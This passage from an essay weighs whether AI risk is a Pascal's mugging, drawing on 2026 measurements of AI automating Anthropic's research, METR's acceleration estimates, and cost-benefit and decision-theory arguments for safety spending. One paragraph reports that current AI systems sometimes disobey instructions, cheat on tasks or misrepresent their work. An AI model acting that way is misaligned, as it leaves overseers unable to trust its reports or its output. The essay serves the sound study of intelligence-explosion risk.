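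A critic could cite the six orders of magnitude in Karger's study to argue that these figures are too high by a similar factor. Dividing the superforecasters' median by a million gives about 1 in 260 million. Some decision rules that philosophers have proposed would ignore a probability that low, but it is still hundreds of millions of times higher than Matthews's 10^-17. The correction is also hard to justify for superforecasters, who have far more practice with probabilities than the graduates in the study.

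The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave answers that look like zero on a graph, and some of them may well put the risk below one in a million. Forecasters who do can say, without contradicting themselves, that the event is too improbable to worry about, but they would need to give reasons for a figure that low, just as the mathematics professors would for 80 per cent.

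## What measurements of AI doing AI research show

In Pascal's mugging, the mugger offers no evidence except his word. For a long time, people who expected an intelligence explosion had little more to offer, because no machine could do AI research and there was nothing to measure. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, and a few outsiders have checked some of them. At one leading company, AI does a large share of the work and models are probably improving faster than before. Nobody has yet shown that better models speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating.

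### Sixty years without an explosion

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports "exactly zero instances" of the process Good described in the sixty years since his article. Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then stalled. People rather than models thought of every major design advance since 2023. Annual spending on AI research grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi thinks that going so long without an instance should make everyone more sceptical.

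Sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical only to the extent that we would have expected one by then. Good's argument requires a machine that can do the work of AI designers, and no such machine existed for nearly all of that time. Believers and sceptics would both have expected no explosion, so the likelihood ratio for that period is close to one.

The figures on slowing progress are also weaker evidence than they look. No model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so gains have to shrink as models near the top. El Louadi also calculated his line of "observed" progress from the growth in computing power and a fixed rule for how much models improve with more of it, so the line can't show whether AI is speeding up research. His argument that people had made all the important discoveries was stronger, and the 2026 figures bear on it directly.

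### How much of the work Claude does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index", which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

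Anthropic had its own models rate the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. The models may give Claude too much credit, but a constant bias would not produce a rise from less than 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. The bigger problem is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of researchers' time, supervising Claude takes no time, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks would raise this figure, and time spent checking its work would lower it.

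Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR, tried to estimate what this means for research. He finds that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every model he considers implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. In a simple model of this kind, where coding and other work matter equally, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of eight). But if AI writes longer code than a person would, the true gain is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

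Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and one person's productivity is not the same as the whole company's (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions in an earlier Anthropic survey.

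A large amount of AI labour can also have a fairly small effect. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reports that the leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. If each agent were worth one researcher, Anthropic's workforce would have grown several times over. Its progress has sped up by much less than that, so either an agent adds far less than a researcher or shortages of something else are holding the work back.

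### Whether progress has sped up

An intelligence explosion would show up as faster improvement in AI models, and estimates of this rose within a few months. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, a technical document about the new model, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate in the card for another model, Haiku 5.5, was about 1.7 times.

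METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The assessment's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

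METR's figure conflicts less with the September card than it seems to, because it covers every cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of that acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. So AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. METR also had newer models to examine.

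The 80 per cent figure is the least reliable here, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had probably not made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. He suggested that one striking result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured, but thinks other causes contributed substantially in late 2025.

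Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while without any feedback from AI doing research.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

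The technology writer Ramez Naam concluded in September that AI had raised the level of capability but not the rate of improvement. In an intelligence explosion, each gain has to bring the next one sooner, so a single jump would be poor evidence for one. Thezvi disagrees with Naam's reading, but grants that the public models alone fit a jump at Claude Mythos Preview with little change in pace otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but outsiders can't test those models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

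Readers still have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its progress. But METR took no payment, and thezvi notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also judged that Anthropic's August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Because METR was unpaid and found something it didn't expect, its testimony is much more credible than the mugger's, but it is no substitute for data that other people can check.

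### Long tasks and open-ended research

METR's time horizons are easier to check. METR estimates how long a set of mostly software tasks takes skilled people, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, which is more relevant to a company that wants to leave a model working unsupervised.

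METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a January 2026 update showed much faster growth since 2024. By then METR was running short of long tasks. It had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even so, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what it could measure.

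Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because a model that completes most of the longest tasks fails too rarely to show where its success rate drops to 50%. The estimate then depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, and a true horizon of 30 hours could be hard to distinguish from one of 100. The measure has therefore become least informative at the point where a further acceleration would be most interesting.

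METR also chooses tasks with clear criteria for success, which a lot of research lacks. The evidence on more open-ended work is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviews studies including Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out. In an early proof of concept that Chan and colleagues cite, an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though one accepted paper doesn't show how often this can happen.

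In September, OpenAI said that, based on its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Chan and colleagues point out that today's systems still need people to step in, because they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and can't complete some tasks. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

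Interns who need help can still save a researcher a lot of time, but the researcher's time limits how much the interns can do. OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have a model that can advance deep learning research.

### Why the feedback does not yet sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to judge whether partial automation of AI research is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define this as an acceleration that would continue with no growth in human staff or training compute. The condition that r must exceed 1 applies once AI does all the research. Before then, the strength of the feedback also depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to total research effort.

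Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1 per cent more effort eventually yields 1 per cent more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has added only about 9 per cent to research effort since coding agents appeared.

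At 9 per cent, an initial 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent, then 0.35 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. AI would more than double the eventual effect of each improvement people make, but progress would slow if the number of people and chips stopped growing. A company in this position could still progress much faster than it used to, as METR thinks Anthropic is doing.

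The conclusion could easily flip. In one of the paper's estimates, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. All else equal, 1 per cent more research effort would then yield about 2.1 per cent more efficiency, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the estimated 9. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent. The 9 per cent comes from engineers' flawed self-reports, although Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising.

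Even feedback above the threshold might not last long. If AI speeds up one part of training but not the others, the slow parts soon limit the overall speed. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. AI could also get rapidly better at tasks with checkable answers, including improving algorithms, without getting much better at the rest. Progress would then accelerate only in a narrow set of abilities, well short of the far superhuman AI that people fear.

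### How much the evidence should change anyone's mind

El Louadi's claim is still true if it means that no AI has repeatedly improved itself without people. Anthropic found no part of its measured research that runs without people. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the claim is now a much weaker argument against an explosion. Good's mechanism requires AI to become useful at AI research and progress to speed up as a result. There is good evidence that AI has become useful and some evidence that progress has sped up as a result, nearly all of it from the year after El Louadi wrote.

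Suppose someone put the probability of an explosion in the next decade at 1 in 1,000 before seeing the results from 2026. They then judge that results like these had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if an explosion is coming and a 3 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 20, so odds of 1 to 999 become 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2 per cent. They should still think an explosion very unlikely, but they can no longer ignore it.

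Most of the disagreement would be about the 3 per cent. A sceptic can say that a very good coding tool would explain nearly all of these results, since it would also produce more code, enthusiastic staff and a one-off jump in progress. If results like these had a 30 per cent chance without an explosion, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 0.2 per cent. Someone else might put the ratio below 1, arguing that with AI involved in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research, strong feedback should have done far more than double the pace. Believers reply that feedback starts out weak. Thezvi thinks a doubling by now is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a well-known fast-takeoff scenario.

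Multiplying a separate ratio for each finding would also be a mistake. If the share of code, the automation index and the staff polls each had a ratio of 20, together they would multiply the odds by 8,000. But once you know that Claude writes most of the code, you would already expect staff to report working faster, so their answers add little. Estimates based on Tadepalli's simulations have a similar problem, because the simulations already used METR's time horizons.

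None of these ratios applies directly to a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low. METR also says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The next results could give clearer evidence for one side or the other. Naam's reading would gain support if Claude comes to lead 60 or 80 per cent of Anthropic's research while the pace stays at about twice the old rate, or if gains appear only on tasks with checkable answers. If the pace rose to three and then four times the old rate while staff and chips grew no faster than before, that would be much harder to explain without strong feedback. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments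 and AI agents, which would help show how strong the feedback is. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident, because its view changed several times as it learned more.

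## How much action could change the outcome, and what it would be worth

Measurements of AI doing AI research can raise or lower the event probability, but they can't show whether a donation, a career or a law would change what happens. People who answer the mugging charge often quote only a figure for the danger, such as 10 or 20 per cent. That isn't enough, for reasons given in an argument from April 2026.

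### God's coin

Imagine that God will toss a coin at the end of time. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think the odds against his being able to do this are a "bajillion" to one. He replies that the fates of ten bajillion people depend on the coin. You say that this sounds a lot like Pascal's mugging. He answers that it can't be, because there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone goes to hell.

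That answer gives you no reason to pay him. The chance of hell is 50 per cent if you keep your wallet and, as far as you can tell, almost exactly the same if you hand it over. The gap between those chances, called the difference probability, is as tiny here as in any other mugging.

The probability of the event still matters because it limits how much any action can reduce the risk. Nobody can cut a 1 in 1,000 risk by more than 1 in 1,000. If a critic shows that a catastrophe is almost impossible, it follows that no one can reduce its probability by much, but showing that it is likely leaves open whether anyone can.

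The April argument supports AI safety work on the grounds that one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is small but not astronomically small. Its reasons are that the outcome is still open and that you are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will make the big decisions. That closeness is weak evidence of influence, since billions of other people are about as close, and many want something else. Better evidence is that American policymakers and their staff are fairly easy to meet, and many already distrust the big technology companies. But meeting them is far from enough to get a law passed, which would itself be far from enough to make superintelligence safe.

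### Whether small contributions add up

People who cite a high risk of catastrophe often assume that the United States or the world as a whole could do something about it. That is fairly plausible for governments, which can fund research and stop companies from releasing dangerous systems, but much less plausible for one donor with $1,000.

The other reply, that many small contributions add up, holds only if the contributions build on one another. If 500,000 strangers could each really raise the chance of heads by one in a million in return for a wallet, paying them all would raise it from 50 to 100 per cent.

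But if 500,000 people all pay the stranger in the original story, the chance of heaven hardly changes, because either he has the power or he doesn't. AI safety research probably lies somewhere between these two cases. Ten teams that try ten different methods have a better chance than one team, but they will all fail if they depend on the same false assumption about how to control a superintelligent system.

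Yudkowsky similarly argues that a large project that must either succeed or fail isn't a Pascal's wager just because each extra dollar has a tiny effect on its odds. The project would be one only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working. When a critic complained about a talk in support of MIRI, Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if its estimate of the chance that safe AI would save the world was 1 in 2,000 or lower, because he doesn't take on long-term projects with odds that low.

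The talk gave an 80 per cent chance that AI arrives eventually, an 80 per cent chance that it kills us if nobody builds in safeguards, a 40 per cent chance that people succeed in building them, and a 30 per cent chance that current work is the reason they succeed. The product is nearly 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky observed that sane people start internet companies at similar odds. The critic replied that the last figure is far too high, because a donor would have to be 30 per cent sure of having picked an organisation that determines whether we survive. If we keep the other three figures, the product stays above 1 in 2,000 as long as the last one is at least 0.2 per cent. That figure is much easier to defend, but nobody in the exchange had evidence for any particular number.

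### One-in-a-million risks

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, suggests that one-in-a-million risks aren't Pascalian. His main example is aviation, where a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still use planes that can fly on one engine if another fails, train pilots for engine failure in simulators, and have them plan for it before each take-off. A pilot who skips the planning will almost certainly come to no harm, but nobody thinks pilots who plan are being fooled by a remote possibility. Astronomers also look for asteroids large enough to kill everyone, although Lewis puts the chance of an impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

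Lewis doesn't claim that all such precautions are worth their cost. Airlines may well spend too much on safety, but if they do, it is because the costs exceed the expected benefits, not because the probability of a crash is small. He also leaves open that something different might apply at a probability of 10^-60.

The chance that one vote decides a large election is below his line. It is roughly between one and ten divided by the number of voters, so with 100 million voters it is at best one in ten million. Suppose the better party would make each of 100 million people $500 better off. At those odds, the expected benefit of your vote is $5,000 to the public, but only a tiny fraction of a cent to you. In a larger country, the chance of deciding the result would be lower but more people would benefit, so it is hard to see why voting should stop making sense once the electorate reaches a certain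 size.

The comparison with voting isn't exact, because there are other reasons to vote, such as keeping democracy going. We also understand the probability better for voting than for AI, because we know how votes become results and can check our models against many past elections. We have nothing like that for the effect of one more AI safety researcher. Some people would therefore call a small probability Pascalian only if it is more or less made up. Lewis prefers to lower the badly supported estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then multiply as usual, which is close to what Karnofsky recommended for charities.

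Whether a risk meets the threshold also depends on how you divide it up. Formal rules for ignoring small probabilities have the same problem. By Lewis's rough estimate, crossing the road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury, which adds up to nearly one in five over 70 years of daily crossings. He therefore suggests that a risk isn't Pascalian if it comes to at least one in a million under some reasonable way of dividing it up.

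### One programme, three probabilities

The two sides can be arguing about different probabilities. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent risk that AI kills everyone, and that a research programme with 10,000 workers would cut this risk by a hundredth, to 4.95 per cent. The programme then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is 1 in 20 million for each worker if divided equally.

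| Probability | Size | Whether it counts as Pascalian |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe happens | 1 in 20 | Not by any threshold suggested so far |
| The programme prevents it | 1 in 2,000 | Right at Yudkowsky's limit, but far above one in a million |
| One worker prevents it | 1 in 20 million | Yes for a critic who judges each career separately; no for Lewis or Yudkowsky, who would judge the programme |

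Even if we count only the eight billion people now alive, and not future generations, the programme saves four million lives in expectation, or 400 per worker. A doctor would be proud to save that many people, although each worker will almost certainly have made no difference.

The figure of 400 lives per worker depends on the programme removing a hundredth of the risk. If it removes a ten-thousandth, each worker saves four lives in expectation, and many people could do more good in another job. The figure is also an average. Worker number 10,001 should expect to add less, since earlier recruits have probably taken the most promising problems.

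### What a government would pay to protect its own citizens

Governments regularly put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. They estimate the value of a statistical life from how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs, or how much people spend on smoke alarms. If 10,000 people will each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they will pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

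Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Using mostly Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next century at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. Spreading the combined risk evenly over the century gives each American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

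They then propose measures, including vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade. They think these would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, this would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even if it all arrives at the end of the decade and they discount it by 7 per cent a year, it is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

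Prevention can be justified without counting trillions of future lives. Shulman and Thornley give those lives no weight, and under their less cautious assumptions (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

However, the 0.1 percentage points are a judgement that, in a huge imagined set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. Under the paper's cautious assumptions, the measures stop being worth the money if the true share is below about 1 in 1,600.

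AI safety is also a very small part of the package. It might cost up to $10 billion, while most of the money goes to biology. Shulman and Thornley show that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making outbreaks like COVID-19 less common, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters to justify the AI spending. Still, $10 billion is much easier to justify. On the same cautious assumptions, it is worth spending if it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, which is about 1/700 of the AI risk they assume for the decade. If the AI risk were only 1 in 100,000, even removing all of it would not be worth $10 billion to Americans.

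### How much to spend on AI alone

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the pandemic as a comparison. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those at risk, and he notes that many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5 per cent of GDP a year.

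No budget would remove the whole risk, so he builds a model of what the money achieves. His main assumptions are these:

- There is a 1 per cent chance that AI causes extinction, and the danger comes once, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The remaining risk, in per cent, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^X, where X is total spending in years of GDP. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. At an initial risk of 0.1 per cent, it is best to spend nothing. He also ran ten million simulations, with the risk anywhere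 from 0 to 2 per cent and wide ranges for the other inputs. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. Spending at least 1 per cent was best in about 65 per cent of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33 per cent.

The main result doesn't fit the calculation he started from. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to mix its units. It measures the value of a life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks, so it counts a decade of spending as if it cost the same as one year. With all ten years counted, the first dollar returns only about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend under his main assumptions is zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above about 2.4 per cent.

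The right budget could still be above zero, because the answer depends heavily on how much the first few billion dollars would achieve. Under the model's main assumptions, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to cut risk by 20 times as much, though across three dangers. Jones also gives a simpler estimate, in which 1 per cent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 per cent of its size. Starting from a 1 per cent risk, that would justify spending about $1,000 per person in total, or roughly $33 billion a year for the United States over ten years. This is far less than 15.8 per cent of GDP, but each year's spending would be more than three times what the earlier package would spend on AI in a decade. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he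 couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the risk is about 1 per cent. But they compare a world that faces the risk with one that has paid to remove it entirely. This makes the difference probability equal to the event probability, which is the highest it could be. Their figure is the value of complete safety, so a government setting a real budget would have to multiply it by the share of the risk that its money could remove.

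### Efforts that do harm, and the cost of delay

Most of these calculations assume that the worst result is wasted money, but safety work can also do harm, for instance by making a dangerous system useful enough to sell. People in the field consider some of each other's most respected projects harmful, though they disagree about which ones.

In the example of the 10,000 workers, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the programme cuts the risk as planned and a 40 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit falls from 400 lives per worker to 80. At 50 per cent each way, it is zero. Someone who can't say which outcome is more likely can't tell whether the programme would help or harm on balance, which is a more serious problem than a small expected benefit.

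Slowing AI down also has a downside, because powerful AI might cure diseases and make people much richer. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)*, in an earlier model by Jones, explosive growth is worth a risk of extinction only if each doubling of income benefits people nearly as much as the last, or if they expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably. Longer lives matter so much because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life. Ten more years might add a great deal to the life of a rich person who would get little from a tenth car.

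The harm from delaying AI is harder to dismiss if we count only people now alive. Suppose about 60 million people die each year and advanced AI would halve that number. A one-year delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, which is as bad as a 0.375 per cent risk of killing all eight billion people. If the risk from AI is 5 per cent, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk by at least a thirteenth. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay for a much smaller reduction in risk, so the two ways of counting can lead to opposite policies.

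Some economists argue that faster growth can reduce the total risk, because a richer society can afford more protection, and growing faster shortens the dangerous period before it can. This makes sense for a danger that threatens us every year until we are rich enough to deal with it. It is less convincing for an intelligence explosion, because faster progress could cause one.

### The dismal theorem

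Counting only people alive today seems to avoid a Pascal's mugging, because it limits the stakes to about eight billion lives. At odds like Matthews's 10^-17, that is too few to justify a $1,000 donation.

Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* how an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can lose this limit even without a mugger. Suppose you want to know how badly a warmer climate could damage the economy. With a limited number of studies, you can't be sure how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Once you allow for the chance that the spread is larger than it looks, the bell curve turns into one with "fat tails", in which probability falls much more slowly as outcomes get more extreme.

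Weitzman combines this with the standard assumption that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. As the possible disasters get larger, their probability falls as a power of their size, but the value of an extra dollar in them rises exponentially, which eventually outpaces the fall in probability. The expected benefit of saving one more dollar for the future is therefore infinite, and no finite amount of data changes that. He called this result the dismal theorem.

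You can remove the infinity by assuming, as Weitzman does, that consumption never falls below some minimum, which he sets using the value people put on staying alive. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1 per cent of what we consume today, and his formula makes an extra dollar at that minimum worth 10,000 times as much as a dollar now. If the survival of civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 0.1 per cent and the dollar is worth a million times as much. Nobody knows which figure is right, yet the policy may depend on it. The problem of Pascal's mugging therefore remains, because a remote and poorly understood outcome can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

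Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the assumption about value is unrealistic. It implies that we should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting us were 10^-1,000,000. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, just as governments put a finite price on a death. He also looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail of the distribution was fat, but for the theorem to apply, people would have to be about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had assumed. This finding is somewhat reassuring about climate change but says very little about AI, because the data include no human extinction or superintelligence.

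His other objection does carry over to AI. The theorem describes how bad things might get but does not include policies. If we could do nothing to stop the very largest asteroids, they should not affect how much we spend on asteroid defence, however terrible they would be. The stranger in the alley ignores this when he offers the 50 per cent chance of hell as a reason to pay him.

But some policies probably would make the worst outcomes a little less likely, and then the limit on the stakes matters again. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government which treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave, and voters would remove it from office. They therefore advise people who care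 about the far future to ask governments only for measures that pass the ordinary cost-benefit test, along with a few extras that present citizens are willing to pay for, such as refuges to help civilisation recover. Private donors don't answer to voters, so they must decide for themselves how much 10^52 future lives should count.

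## Decision rules for when probabilities cannot be agreed

A government deciding whether to spend $10 billion on AI safety might have one adviser who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this decade at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 1 in 100,000. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the money could be well worth spending at 1 per cent but not at 1 in 100,000. If neither can persuade the other, the government has to choose without an agreed probability, and economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so. Some of these rules call for far more drastic precautions than expected value does, and some would also make a person following them more willing to pay Pascal's mugger.

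### What people may disagree about

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for decisions where analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the world works, how likely each outcome is, or how good or bad it would be. Disagreement about any one of these is enough, and an intelligence explosion involves all three. Economists disagree about whether extra AI researchers would achieve much without extra chips. Estimates of the danger run from almost zero to above 50 per cent, and people who count future generations can reach the opposite policy from people who don't.

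In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) treats this as a matter of degree. If all you know is that a probability lies between 1 and 99 per cent, you know almost nothing, but a range from 1.99 to 2 per cent is practically a single number. He thinks most regulatory problems lie somewhere in between.

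Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that uncertainty of this kind exists, because every choice implies a probability, even a government's refusal to pay for a safety measure. But a choice can imply a probability that nobody has reason to trust. Sunstein replies that you could work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and the dogs can still face uncertainty.

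### A range of probabilities instead of one number

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. The other holds 100 balls, but you don't know how many are red and how many black. You win $100 if you correctly guess the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn whose mix they know.

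No single probability can explain this. If you would rather bet on black from the known urn, you must think the unknown urn gives black a chance below 50 per cent. If you would also rather bet on red from the known urn, you must think the unknown urn gives red a chance below 50 per cent too, but the two chances have to add up to 100 per cent.

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by suggesting that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value across the set. If you think between 30 and 70 per cent of the balls in the unknown urn are black, a bet on either colour has a lowest expected value of $30. A bet on the known urn is worth $50, so you prefer it.

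They prove that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions will choose as if following this rule. The most distinctive condition is that if two bets are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is never worse than either. With the unknown urn it is better, because if a fair coin decides whether you bet on black or red, your chance of winning is exactly 50 per cent, whatever the urn contains.

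The proof shows that a cautious person can use a range of probabilities consistently. It doesn't show how wide the range should be, because the theorem derives the range from the person's own preferences. A government would still have to decide whose estimates to include.

### Three options and two futures

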